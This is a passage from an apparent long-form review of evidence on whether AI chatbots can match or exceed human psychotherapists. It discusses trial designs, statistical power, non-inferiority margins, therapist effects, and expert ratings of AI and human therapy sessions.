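Even within one trial, two therapies may tie on average although each works better for a different group of patients. Wampold and colleagues describe a study of depressed people who were caring for a relative. CBT worked better for those who had been caregivers for a long time, and psychodynamic therapy worked better for those who had started more recently. If the researchers had looked only at the overall average, they might have concluded that the choice of therapy made no difference.

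### Researchers' own preferences

Researcher allegiance is a researcher's belief that one of the treatments is better. It can affect results without any dishonesty. A team that has spent years developing a therapy will probably train its own therapists well, while those delivering the comparison therapy may get only a short course and a brief manual. Across 29 meta-analyses that Cuijpers and colleagues cite, the correlation between allegiance and results was 0.26. This is equivalent to a *d* of 0.54, far more than the likely difference between most therapies.

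Wampold and colleagues argue that researchers' allegiance to a therapy strengthens their case, because it should make treatments look more different than they are, yet they found hardly any differences. Tolin asked the trials' lead researchers which therapy they had favoured. CBT did better in trials run by people who preferred it, but it kept a significant advantage after he adjusted for this.

When one therapy does better than another in a trial, supporters of the other can nearly always find something unfair in the comparison. In one trial of marital therapy, 3% of couples who received insight-oriented therapy were divorced four years later, compared with 38% of those who received behavioural therapy. Neil Jacobson, who helped develop the reliable change index, objected that the insight therapists' manual allowed general clinical skills that the behavioural manual didn't mention. He may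 have been right, in which case the trial compared two manuals as much as two therapies.

Companies that test their own AI will have a financial interest as well as an allegiance. They can fine-tune the AI for months and then compare it with whichever therapists are available. Critics of AI could just as easily test a badly prompted chatbot against excellent clinicians.

### One AI, two therapies

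In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first trial to compare two AI-delivered therapies. They randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to four weeks of CBT, four weeks of psychodynamic therapy, or a waiting list, with 34 people in each group. Both therapies used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a separate agent checked each reply against the treatment protocol. Participants could send up to 75 messages a day and did not know which therapy they were getting. Because the same model delivered both therapies, differences in therapist skill could not explain a difference in results.

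On a 68-point social anxiety questionnaire, the psychodynamic group improved by 9.6 points, the CBT group by 8.8 and the waiting list by 6.6. The two therapies did not differ significantly, and neither did significantly better than the waiting list at the end of treatment. The effect size (*d*) relative to the waiting list was 0.43 for psychodynamic therapy and 0.18 for CBT. A month later the effect sizes were 0.65 and 0.51, and only the psychodynamic result was significant.

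These comparisons don't show that the psychodynamic version worked better, because they use people's scores at each point, and the psychodynamic group started 2.3 points below the waiting list. Subtracting that starting advantage reduces the group's difference from the waiting list from 5.3 points to 3.0 at the end of treatment, and from 7.9 to 5.6 a month later. The 5.6 is slightly less than the 6.2 points for CBT, which had no starting advantage.

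The tie between the two therapies is also very uncertain. At the end of treatment, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 SD in favour of psychodynamic therapy to 0.3 SD in favour of CBT. The trial was so small that, even with no dropouts, it had only about a 13% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 SD. About a third of the people in the AI groups had no final score, compared with 15% of those on the waiting list. The analysis allows for some kinds of missing data, but it could still mislead if people left because the AI wasn't helping.

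Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that people on the waiting list did unusually well because they filled in a questionnaire every week, which may have led them to notice and confront what they were avoiding. Looking forward to a new AI treatment may also have helped. The researchers admit that this is speculative, and regression to the mean could also have contributed. They had not published an analysis plan in advance, and they accept that they lack evidence that either therapy works better than the passage of time plus regular measurement.

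Participants reported a good alliance with the AI, with an average score of about 25 out of 30 in both groups by the fourth week. If the researchers had measured only alliance and before-to-after change, both therapies would have looked like clear successes.

### Reading a tie between an AI and a therapist

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference when one exists. Suppose an AI and a group of therapists get similar results in a trial with no other group. They may be equally good. It may also be that neither helped and both groups of patients would have improved anyway, or that one is better but the trial was too small, too short or too poorly measured to show it. A waiting-list group can help rule out the possibility that neither helped. The waiting-list group in *Anna vs. Judith* didn't rule this out, so the tie between the two therapies is hardly evidence that both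 work.

If a trial with 50 clients per group finds no significant difference between the AI and the therapists, that is only weak evidence that they are equally good. This result would occur 95% of the time if they were equally good, and about 83% of the time if the AI were worse by 0.2 standard deviations. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should afterwards put the probability that they are equally good at only about 53%.

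A tie is stronger evidence against a large lead than against a small one. If the AI were 0.44 better than average therapists, about as good as the best therapist anyone could identify, a trial of that size would still fail to detect the lead about 41% of the time. That figure doesn't include the extra uncertainty from using only a few therapists. A tie in a small trial therefore makes a superhuman AI less likely but doesn't rule it out. Trials designed to show that an AI is not worse than therapists by more than a fixed margin require more than a non-significant difference.

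Adding a waiting list to every trial only partly solves the problem. If therapy beats the waiting list by 0.8, the trial can detect large differences, but it might still miss a difference of 0.2. To check whether it can detect one that small, researchers would need to include two treatments known to differ by about 0.2, and the Dodo debate is about whether such pairs exist. Supportive counselling and other therapies for depression are one possible pair, since counselling did worse by 0.20 across 30 comparisons, but that gap depended heavily on researcher allegiance.

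Comparing results across separate trials is even riskier. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* reanalysed trials from Western countries and found that therapy's effect was about 0.23 larger against a waiting list than against usual care. An AI tested against a waiting list could therefore appear to beat therapists tested against usual care, even if the two were equally good.

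### Do common factors set a ceiling?

Therapies may get similar results in trials because they are about equally effective, not because the trials failed to detect a difference. If all good therapies work through alliance, hope and a believable plan, and competent therapists already provide about as much of these as clients can use, then an AI with better techniques would add little and would tie with good therapists in a trial of any size. This is a serious possibility for depression, where the pooled results are so close.

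The alliance gives some idea of how hard it would be to do much better than average therapists. If the whole correlation of just under 0.3 between alliance and outcome were causal, raising a client's alliance by one SD would improve her outcome by a little under 0.3 SD. To beat average therapists by 0.44 SD through alliance alone, an AI would then have to raise it by about one and a half SDs, or by about three if only half of the correlation is causal. Many clients already rate their alliance near the top of the scale, so researchers might not be able to measure such an increase.

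But even if today's therapies work equally well, something else may work better. Therapists who use the same therapy still differ in their results, so the average therapist can't be getting the best results possible. More than half of depressed clients don't see their symptoms fall by half, and nobody has shown that they couldn't benefit from better help. If therapies achieve similar results in different ways, as Cuijpers and colleagues think possible, an AI might also do better by combining those methods.

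Any ceiling would also apply to averages. CBT and psychodynamic therapy might have tied among the caregivers overall, but each group of caregivers would have done better with the therapy that suited it. An AI that could tell which client needed which therapy might beat both without inventing a new technique. A trial with 393 clients per group would almost never miss a true lead of 0.44, so a tie in a trial that large would be strong evidence that the AI was not superhuman for those clients.

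## Trials that compare AI with human therapists

Most trials of AI therapy don't include therapists. Researchers assign some people to a chatbot and the others to a waiting list, a workbook or a different chatbot, and the choice of comparison affects what they can conclude.

### What each comparison can show

A trial with a waiting list tests whether people do better with the AI than they would by waiting. The best-known example is the 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The researchers randomised 210 adults to use it or to wait. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), users spent an average of six hours with Therabot, about as long as eight therapy sessions. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, called the results comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. But the trial included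 no therapists, so he was comparing it with other trials, whose clients and control groups may have been different. The trial is evidence that Therabot helps, but it can't show whether a therapist would have helped more.

Comparing an AI with self-help material tests whether talking to the AI adds anything to the written material. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either a generative AI CBT app or a digital CBT workbook for six weeks. If the app's users did better, the reason would probably be the conversation or the extra time they spent on it, since both groups had CBT.

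Comparing a specialised chatbot with a general one tests whether the specialised design improves results. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, studied 147 adults who used ordinary ChatGPT, used an app with structured sessions of solution-focused therapy, or only filled in questionnaires. After three weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire group, with a *d* of 0.47 for the therapy app and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure, but Kuta planned the trial around a very large effect of 1.24 SD, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. About 62% of ChatGPT users completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% of therapy app users.

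Usual care means whatever people would have received anyway, which could be a therapist, a few visits to a doctor or a place on a waiting list. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, researchers offered the chatbot Wysa to people in London who were waiting for NHS Talking Therapies. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.6 points with or without Wysa. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, randomised 76 and lost touch with 30 of those, so they could have missed a useful benefit. A health service deciding whether to buy the app needs this kind of trial, but the trial compares the app with therapists only if usual care is therapy.

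### Pooling the chatbot trials

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a new meta-analysis of 20 generative AI trials. AI had an advantage of 0.21 SD for depression (plausible range 0.02 to 0.41) and 0.14 SD for anxiety (−0.02 to 0.31). A more cautious method widened the range for depression enough to include zero. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few followed participants for more than three months.

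Other reviews from 2026 report larger effects for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect of 0.40 for depression across ten trials, but only 0.03 for anxiety across eight. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports 0.46 for depression across 11 trials, with a range of −0.10 to 1.02. Results varied so much between those trials that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 1.50 in the chatbot's favour to 0.58 against it.

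*Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms* (Yip, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 trials without pooling their results. In analyses that counted everyone randomised, 4 of 16 AI treatments reduced depression significantly more than the control condition did, and 1 of 14 did so for anxiety. Only one trial used generative AI, so the review is mainly about older chatbots with scripted replies. None of the control groups had a therapist; participants were put on a waiting list or given a book, a self-guided programme, a different kind of AI or nothing.

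Comparing the 0.21 with the effect of 0.75 that Miguel and colleagues found for therapy would be unfair to AI, because some of the AI trials used another chatbot as the comparison, and that chatbot may also have helped. Some chatbot trials also recruit people who aren't seeking treatment, as Kuta's did, and they have less room to improve. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with students, avoids the first problem by analysing comparisons with other chatbots separately. But pooling trials that didn't include therapists can't produce a comparison with them.

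### A chatbot against group therapy

In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomised 977 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks with Kai, a chatbot that works through WhatsApp or iMessage, to group therapy led by a licensed clinical psychologist, or to a waiting list. By the end, anxiety scores on the GAD-7 had improved by 2.1 points more with Kai than with group therapy. Among students who started with a score of 10 or more, 57% of the Kai group had dropped below 10, compared with 10% of the group therapy students.

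The waiting-list results make Kai's lead over group therapy much less impressive. Students in group therapy got worse by 1.2 points, the same as those on the waiting list, so the therapy had no measurable benefit for anxiety. Kai's users improved by 0.9 points, which means more than half of Kai's lead came from the therapy group's decline. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, the lead researcher says that the trial took place during a long period of stress in Israel, when a weekly group may not have been enough for some students. She declines to call the AI "better than therapy". She is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot.

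The wellbeing result is harder to dismiss, because group therapy did beat the waiting list on the WHO-5, and Kai beat group therapy by 5.6 points out of 100, or about 0.4 SD. On depression, Kai led group therapy by 0.65 points on the PHQ-9, which was not significant by the researchers' strict standard.

Students spent about the same time on both treatments. Kai's users averaged 82 minutes a week, and students in group therapy attended an average of 77 minutes. But each therapy group had about 20 members. If they shared the psychologist's attention equally, each got four and a half minutes of a 90-minute session, while Kai's users had the chatbot to themselves. Comparing Kai with individual therapy would have been a much harder test.

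A second paper, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports nearly identical results for 995 students. The treatments, country and dates match, so it almost certainly reports the same trial and shouldn't count as a replication.

### The Stockholm feedback trial

Hlynsson and colleagues compared AI feedback with individual human support in the Stockholm trial. They randomised 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups worked through the same nine-week internet course of CBT, which included exercises such as facing feared situations, and the sixth went on a waiting list.

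Four of the five treatment groups also received written feedback on their homework about once a week. For two of these groups, three licensed psychologists and ten psychology students in their final term of clinical training wrote the feedback. For the other two, an OpenAI model drafted it, and a licensed psychologist checked each message before sending it but never changed one. The researchers told one AI group and one human group the truth about who was writing, and told the other two the opposite. The fifth group got no feedback.

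On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, social anxiety fell from about 40 points to the high 20s with both AI and human feedback. The AI groups finished 1.15 points worse than the human groups (*d* = 0.10), but the difference wasn't significant. The groups also didn't differ significantly in depression, general anxiety, alliance or unwanted effects of treatment.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Plausible range | Difference in SDs |
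|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback minus human feedback | 1.15 | −3.62 to 5.91 | 0.10 |
| The same, only people with final scores | 3.12 | −1.24 to 7.48 | 0.28 |
| Told "AI" minus told "human" | −0.73 | −5.52 to 4.06 | −0.07 |
| Any feedback minus no feedback | 0.96 | −4.69 to 6.60 | 0.09 |
| Any treatment minus waiting list | −13.64 | −17.96 to −9.31 | −1.23 |

A positive number means that the first group in the comparison ended up more anxious.

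The trial didn't test for superhuman performance, because most of the human writers were students and the researchers had instructed the model to match the style and clinical content of human feedback. The psychologist's review didn't change the wording, but it means that the results don't directly apply to an AI working alone.

### Why "no difference" was not enough

In a superiority trial, the AI succeeds if the whole plausible range for the difference is in its favour. In a non-inferiority trial, the range may cross zero, but it must not extend past a set margin on the side where the AI is worse. The margin in the Stockholm trial was 3.32 points, or 0.30 SD. The range extended to 5.91 points worse, so the AI didn't pass, though it didn't clearly fail either, because the best estimate was well inside the margin. In a separate analysis, Hlynsson and colleagues estimated a 79% probability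 that the two kinds of feedback were within 0.30 SD of each other, a 17% probability that the AI was worse by more than that, and a 4% probability that it was better by more than that.

The main problem was a lack of data. ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the trial's entry in a public registry, lists a target of 480 participants and a planned end to recruitment at the end of May 2026. But recruitment stopped in April with 263 participants. Of the 176 people assigned to feedback, only 96 provided a final score.

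The standard error of the difference, meaning its typical chance error, was 2.41 points, or 0.22 SD. That is about the error expected with 42 people per group, although each group started with 88. With an error that large, the trial had only about a 28% chance of showing non-inferiority even if AI and human feedback were equally good. Hlynsson and colleagues put the chance at 50–60%, which is roughly right for a trial of this size with no missing scores.

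The researchers also registered the trial about seven months after recruitment began, so outsiders can't confirm from the registry that they chose the margin before seeing any data. Nothing suggests they adjusted it to suit the results, since they would then have chosen a margin the AI could meet. One of the three researchers, Per Carlbring, had received fees from OpenAI within the previous three years.

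Passing the test would have been a modest achievement anyway, because an AI could count as non-inferior and still get worse results than nearly all therapists. If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes (an ICC of 0.05), a therapist who is 0.30 SD below average gets worse results than about 91% of other therapists. Heinrich and colleagues found that therapists accounted for less than 1% of the variance in guided internet therapy, so hardly any therapist there would be that far below average.

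A non-inferiority margin also makes sense only if it is smaller than the benefit of the human treatment. The researchers had expected feedback to improve results by 0.46 SD. The course itself clearly helped, but people who got no feedback did about as well as people who got it. If feedback improves results by less than the margin of 0.30 SD, then giving no feedback would also count as non-inferior to a therapist's feedback. The estimate for the group without feedback is very uncertain, because only 20 of its 44 members gave a final score. Still, Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that the trial lacks clear assay sensitivity for comparing AI with human feedback.

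The trial gives some evidence against a large AI advantage. The plausible range extends to only 3.62 points in the AI's favour, or 0.33 SD, which is less than the 0.44 SD needed to match the best therapist identifiable from records. But if weekly feedback hardly matters in this course, even feedback written by a perfect therapist couldn't have produced much of a lead. In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), Carlbring says the trial has not shown that AI can replace psychologists, and the team plans a larger one.

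### What participants believed

People may do worse with an AI simply because they expect less from it. Before treatment, applicants rated the credibility of the course at 35 on average with human feedback and 30 with AI feedback, and 74% rated the human version higher. Such beliefs can greatly affect how people respond to treatment. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study of a drug for social anxiety in which patients who were told the drug was a placebo with side effects responded less than a third as often as patients who knew what they were taking.

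The deception was meant to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of these expectations. Half of each group was meant to believe that a human had written their feedback, so comparing everyone who got AI feedback with everyone who got human feedback tests the effect of the writing itself. Comparing people told "AI" with people told "human" tests the effect of the belief, and this comparison found no detectable difference in symptoms or alliance.

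Many participants doubted what they were told about who wrote their feedback. At the end, participants rated the source from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). Those correctly told it was a human gave an average of 58. Those told it was a human when it was an AI gave 35, not much more than the 30 from those told it was an AI when it was a human. All of them had agreed in advance that they might be misled, which probably made them suspicious. The trial therefore shows that a weak belief about the source had little effect, but a firm one might still matter.

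### Few therapists and many clients

To have an 80% chance of detecting an AI lead of 0.2 SD, a trial needs a standard error of about 0.071 SD. That is 0.2 divided by 2.8, the sum of 1.96 for statistical significance and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The standard error in the Stockholm trial was 0.22 SD, about three times as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, the trial would have needed about nine times as many people in its feedback groups, or roughly 1,600 instead of 176. About 790 would have been enough if everyone had returned the final questionnaire.

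This calculation leaves out differences between therapists. With the total variance again set to 1, the ICC is the variance between therapists, and 1 − ICC is the variance between clients of the same therapist.

Now take *k* therapists with *m* clients each. Averaging over *k* therapists divides the first variance by *k*. It doesn't shrink further with more clients per therapist, because extra clients of one therapist give no information about the others. Averaging over all *k* × *m* clients divides the second variance by *k* × *m*. The variance of the human group's average is therefore

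ICC/*k* + (1 − ICC)/(*k* · *m*)

As *m* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. With 13 therapists and an ICC of 0.05, the first term is 0.0038, so the standard error can't fall below 0.062 SD. Even with unlimited clients, such a trial couldn't reliably detect an AI lead of less than about 0.17 SD over therapists in general.

| Therapists | Smallest lead detectable with unlimited clients | Clients needed per group to detect a lead of 0.2 SD |
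|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 SD | impossible |
| 10 | 0.20 SD | about 20,000 |
| 13 | 0.17 SD | about 1,500 |
| 20 | 0.14 SD | about 730 |
| 50 | 0.09 SD | about 460 |
| 100 | 0.06 SD | about 410 |

The table assumes an ICC of 0.05, 80% power and no missing scores. Going from 10 therapists to 20 reduces the number of clients needed in each group by about 19,000, so a trial team with extra money should nearly always spend it on more therapists.

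In the Stockholm trial, differences between therapists were probably a smaller problem than missing questionnaires. If these differences accounted for 0.7% of the variance in outcomes, the upper end of what Heinrich and colleagues found in internet therapy, 13 therapists would be enough to detect a lead of about 0.07 SD, given unlimited clients. Hlynsson and colleagues left these differences out of their analysis because they had too little data to estimate them, so their plausible range may be slightly too narrow.

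Group therapy has a similar problem, since members of a group share a psychologist and also influence one another. The 324 students in the Kai trial's therapy arm would have formed about 16 groups. If the ICC for groups were 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 166 students treated separately. The published analysis treats all 324 as independent. Kai's lead on anxiety would remain after a correction of that size, but the small difference in depression would become even less certain.

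### One AI, many versions

If every client talks to the same AI, the variance of the AI group's average has no ICC/*k* term. It is (1 − ICC) divided by the number of clients, so researchers can measure that AI's results as precisely as they like by recruiting more clients. They can't do this for therapists in general, because the ICC/*k* term remains however many clients they recruit.

The drawback is that the result applies only to that AI. A hundred therapists have different weaknesses, which partly average out, whereas a model that handles bereavement badly does so with every bereaved client.

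Models also change, sometimes during a trial. Hlynsson and colleagues used one OpenAI model in the first weeks of their trial and GPT-5.1 after that, so their result combines the two. Nobody knows how much successive versions differ in their effect on clients. If they differed as much as therapists do at an ICC of 0.05, two versions would typically be about 0.25 SD apart, which is more than the 0.2 SD lead that a large trial might be designed to detect. A trial of one version couldn't show that the next is better, though it might well be.

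Researchers can keep the model and its instructions fixed during a trial, then compare each new version with the previous one. This is cheaper than recruiting therapists again, but small losses can add up. If each version may be up to 0.30 SD worse than the last, an AI could get 0.9 SD worse over three updates without failing a test. Researchers would therefore need to compare it with humans again from time to time.

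### Testing AI against the best therapists

A trial comparing AI with the best therapists could start with the records of 200 therapists who have each treated at least 30 people with the same problem. The researchers would recruit the 20 with the best results and 20 chosen at random from the 200, then randomly assign new clients to the AI, the top therapists or the randomly chosen ones. If therapists account for 5% of the variation in client outcomes (an ICC of 0.05), the top group's new clients should do about 0.30 standard deviations better than the average therapist's.

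The ordinary therapists would provide a check on the trial. If the top group didn't beat them by roughly 0.30 SD, either the records were misleading or the trial wasn't sensitive enough, and a tie between the top group and the AI would be weak evidence that they were equally good.

Therapists chosen from the top tenth have about half the variance of therapists in general, so the trial needs fewer clients. About 490 final scores per group, or 25 per therapist, would give an 80% chance of detecting an AI lead of 0.2 SD over the top group, and a better than 90% chance of detecting the expected gap between the two human groups. An AI with a 0.2 SD lead over the top group would be about 0.50 SD better than the average therapist. The trial would probably miss a real lead of only 0.05 SD.

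Both human groups would have to accept whichever clients they were given, so that nobody could improve their results by choosing easy cases. Clients would have to accept either kind of provider, so the result would apply only to people who are open to both. In Stockholm, 27% of participants said they strongly preferred a human and 5% strongly preferred an AI, and all of them had volunteered for a study that mentioned AI in its recruitment.

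The researchers would then have to decide how much treatment each client gets. Giving every client equal hours would test whether the AI or the therapists help clients more per hour. But a chatbot's availability at midnight may be a large part of its value, and limiting it to one session a week would remove that. To test whether clients are better off with the AI, the researchers should let each provider work as it normally would and record the hours. If they also want to test whether the AI is more skilled, they would need another group that gets the AI for the same number of hours as clients get with the therapists.

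Blinding creates a similar conflict. Researchers can hide who is writing if all therapy takes place by text, but therapists who earned their records face to face may be much less effective that way. It would be unfair to treat them as the best in a medium they rarely use. A fairer trial would let them work in person, although clients would know who was treating them. Interviewers who don't know which treatment a client had could rate her symptoms to supplement her own questionnaires, and researchers could measure her expectations before she starts. A text-only trial that deceives clients about who is writing would be a useful addition, provided that the therapists' records also came from text therapy.

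Follow-up should last at least a year or two, since one group's clients may relapse sooner than the other's. The Stockholm researchers planned to collect scores three and six months after treatment, with the last due by February 2027. A longer trial would need a rule about whether clients can keep using the AI after the treatment period. If human therapy ends after 16 weeks but clients can still use the AI, the scores two years later will compare finished treatment with continuing treatment. Taking the AI away from a randomly chosen half of its users would show how much of the benefit lasts without it.

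Missing scores could still invalidate the comparison. Suppose the AI's clients appear to do 0.2 SD better, but 45% of the final scores are missing in each group, as in Stockholm. The lead would disappear if, among clients with missing scores, the AI's had done just 0.24 SD worse than the therapists'. With 10% missing, they would have to have done 1.8 SD worse, which is hardly plausible. Researchers should therefore keep contacting clients who quit treatment and pay them to complete questionnaires. Even with complete data, about 1,500 clients would be too few to compare rare harms.

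## Ratings of sessions by experts, lay readers and AI judges

A trial like that would take years, while rating a recorded session takes an hour or two, so most claims that AI does better than therapists are based on ratings of what each said. These ratings are a proxy for outcome, so they can support a claim of superhuman therapy only if raters agree on what a good session looks like and clients whose sessions get higher ratings improve more.

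### How experts score a session

The standard scale for rating CBT sessions is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). A trained rater reviews a whole session and scores each of 11 items from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. The items cover the structure of the session, the choice and use of CBT methods, and general skills such as warmth. Trials usually require a score of at least 40. A revised version, the CTS-R, has 12 items and works in much the same way. *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial* describes 3 points on a CTS-R item as just about competent and more than 5 as "expert".

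Raters agree only moderately. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, trainers who all scored the same 15 sessions had an ICC of 0.61, which means that 61% of the variance in scores came from real differences between sessions and the other 39% came from the raters. At that level of agreement, two people who score the same session will typically differ by about 0.9 SD. The trainers agreed 93% of the time on whether a session reached 40 points, but that is easy if most sessions score well above or below 40.

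Raters can agree much less on single items than on total scores. For a similar scale, *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence* reports good agreement on total scores, but an ICC of only 0.12 for how well therapists summarised and 0.25 for how well they checked the client's mood. Agreement was also low on the items about the therapeutic relationship, where AI tends to score best.

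Training helps raters agree. The raters in Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, attended a two-day workshop and practised together, and their ICC on practice sessions was at least 0.85. Averaging several raters' scores also improves reliability. If a single rater's ICC is 0.61, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.89. But averaging can't remove a preference that all the raters share, such as one for polished sentences.

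Patients and therapists may also disagree about the treatment they took part in. Bergvall and colleagues asked both how closely the finished treatment had followed CBT, and found essentially no agreement between their answers (ICC = −0.14).

### The Limbic study

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Limbic, a British company that sells the system they tested. The "layer" is software that sits between the client and an ordinary language model. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) compares it to a clinical supervisor, because it checks each message for emotional states and safety concerns, then revises the model's draft reply.

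In the study, 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text session with a plain language model, the same model with Limbic's layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. 22 clinicians rated the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who had provided each session. According to the company, models with the layer scored 43% higher than models without it and beat the therapists on every aspect of competence. It reports that 74.3% of the sessions with the layer scored above the top tenth of human sessions. The clients rated the AI and the therapists about equally.

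It isn't clear which rating the 74.3% refers to. Limbic's summary links it to "clinician wellbeing ratings", but the company's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, gives the figure without naming a measure.

The top tenth of sessions is also different from the top tenth of therapists. Both Intelligibberish and Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists* report that there were six therapists. If the three groups were the same size, each therapist had about 13 sessions, and the top tenth was about eight sessions. A session can rank that high because the therapist is excellent, the client was forthcoming or the rater was generous, so all eight could have come from therapists of ordinary ability on good days.

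Even so, the AI's lead is large. If its scores varied as much as the therapists' did, having 74.3% of them above that cutoff would put its average about 1.9 SD above the human average. A top therapist's average depends on how much of the variation in session scores lies between therapists. Bergvall and colleagues found 39% when observers rated how closely sessions followed CBT. With that figure, a therapist better than 98% of her colleagues would average about 1.25 SD above the human average, which is still below the AI's average.

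This assumes that the six therapists were typical, and Intelligibberish notes that the study doesn't specify how experienced they were. They also had to work by text, which may not be how they work best. The result is good evidence that clinicians rate Limbic's transcripts very highly, but it doesn't show whether the AI would also outscore the best therapists working as they normally do.

### More use and more recovery

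Rollwage and colleagues also studied outcomes, using 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Some users were members of the public in North America, and others were NHS Talking Therapies patients who were also seeing a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

Nobody assigned these users to high or low exposure. The layer operates mostly in structured sessions and little in open chat. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, which tested Limbic's app, describes it as self-directed, so exposure probably depends a good deal on what users choose to do. Users with the energy for structured exercises may already be recovering, and those who feel no better after a week may stop using the app. Conscientious NHS patients may use the app more and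 also miss fewer appointments with their therapist.

Differences of this kind could produce the whole gap. Suppose motivated people recover 60% of the time and everyone else 25% of the time, whatever app they use. If 77% of the high-exposure users were motivated, compared with 23% of the others, the two groups' recovery rates would be 52% and 33%. The real groups may not differ that much in motivation, and the layer may well have caused some of the gap. A trial that randomly switched the layer on for some users and off for others could measure how much.

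### Good at warmth, less good at technique

Other researchers have reported more mixed results. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues in which 65 students with mild or moderate distress each had a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot when it was time to move to the next phase. Graduate students scored the transcripts for competence on a scale with the same maximum (66) and threshold (40).

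The chatbot averaged 38.1 points and reached the threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Human therapists in 18 earlier studies averaged 40.3, though the gap was no longer significant when the researchers used only the six most rigorous studies. The chatbot did better than the humans on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse at identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding clients towards their own discoveries and adapting its methods to the person.

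A difference of 2.2 points means little here, because the human scores came from other raters and other clients, and the students knew that they were scoring an AI. Prejudice against AI doesn't easily explain the difference between warmth and technique, since it should have lowered both scores. But this difference conflicts with the Limbic study, in which the AI was ahead on technique as well, though the two studies used different systems and raters. Older models did have this weakness in technique. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* reports that therapists outperformed ChatGPT-3.5 at setting an agenda, eliciting feedback and applying CBT techniques.

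*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) counts what models do in therapy but doesn't score how well they do it. The researchers, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, sorted therapists' turns into ten kinds of "move", such as asking for information, reflecting what the client said, challenging a belief and teaching a skill. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra write the next turn at each point in real therapy transcripts.

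All three models asked more questions than the therapists, often when the client had already said enough to move on. They continued skills exercises that the therapist had begun, but rarely began one themselves. When the models ran whole sessions with a simulated client, they taught almost no skills. The researchers then made each model choose a move from a menu before replying. This roughly halved the average gap between the models' choices and the therapists', but skills teaching still made up at most 2% of moves in the sessions that models led.

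Baldo and colleagues don't claim that the human pattern is better, and the therapists spoke whereas the models wrote. But the finding points to a weakness in studies that rate one reply at a time, because each of a model's questions may look excellent and the reader can't tell that the model never offered the exercise.

### Readers who compare single replies

Many of the comparisons that favour AI are based on ratings by readers. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people read replies to someone's problem without knowing who had written them. They generally rated AI replies as highly as human ones, sometimes higher, and often as more empathic. Several of these studies recruited readers online rather than among clinicians, and lay readers may be less likely than clinicians to notice when a reply agrees with something that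 should be questioned.

In a stricter test, Lamm asked 54 clinicians to read five invented messages from patients with a condition involving persistent physical symptoms. The clinicians had experience of either internet CBT or the condition. Each message had one reply from an experienced therapist and one from a language model. On a 5-point scale, the clinicians rated the overall quality of the AI's replies at 4.00 on average and the therapist's at 3.96 (*d* = 0.06). The AI's replies scored higher on empathy (*d* = 0.42), and the therapist's scored very slightly higher on helpfulness. In their comments, clinicians described the AI's replies as polished but generic, too empathic at times and not challenging enough.

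With 54 raters, the study measures fairly precisely what clinicians think of ten pieces of text. It is much weaker evidence about therapists, because one person wrote all five human replies, and recruiting more clinicians as raters wouldn't change that.

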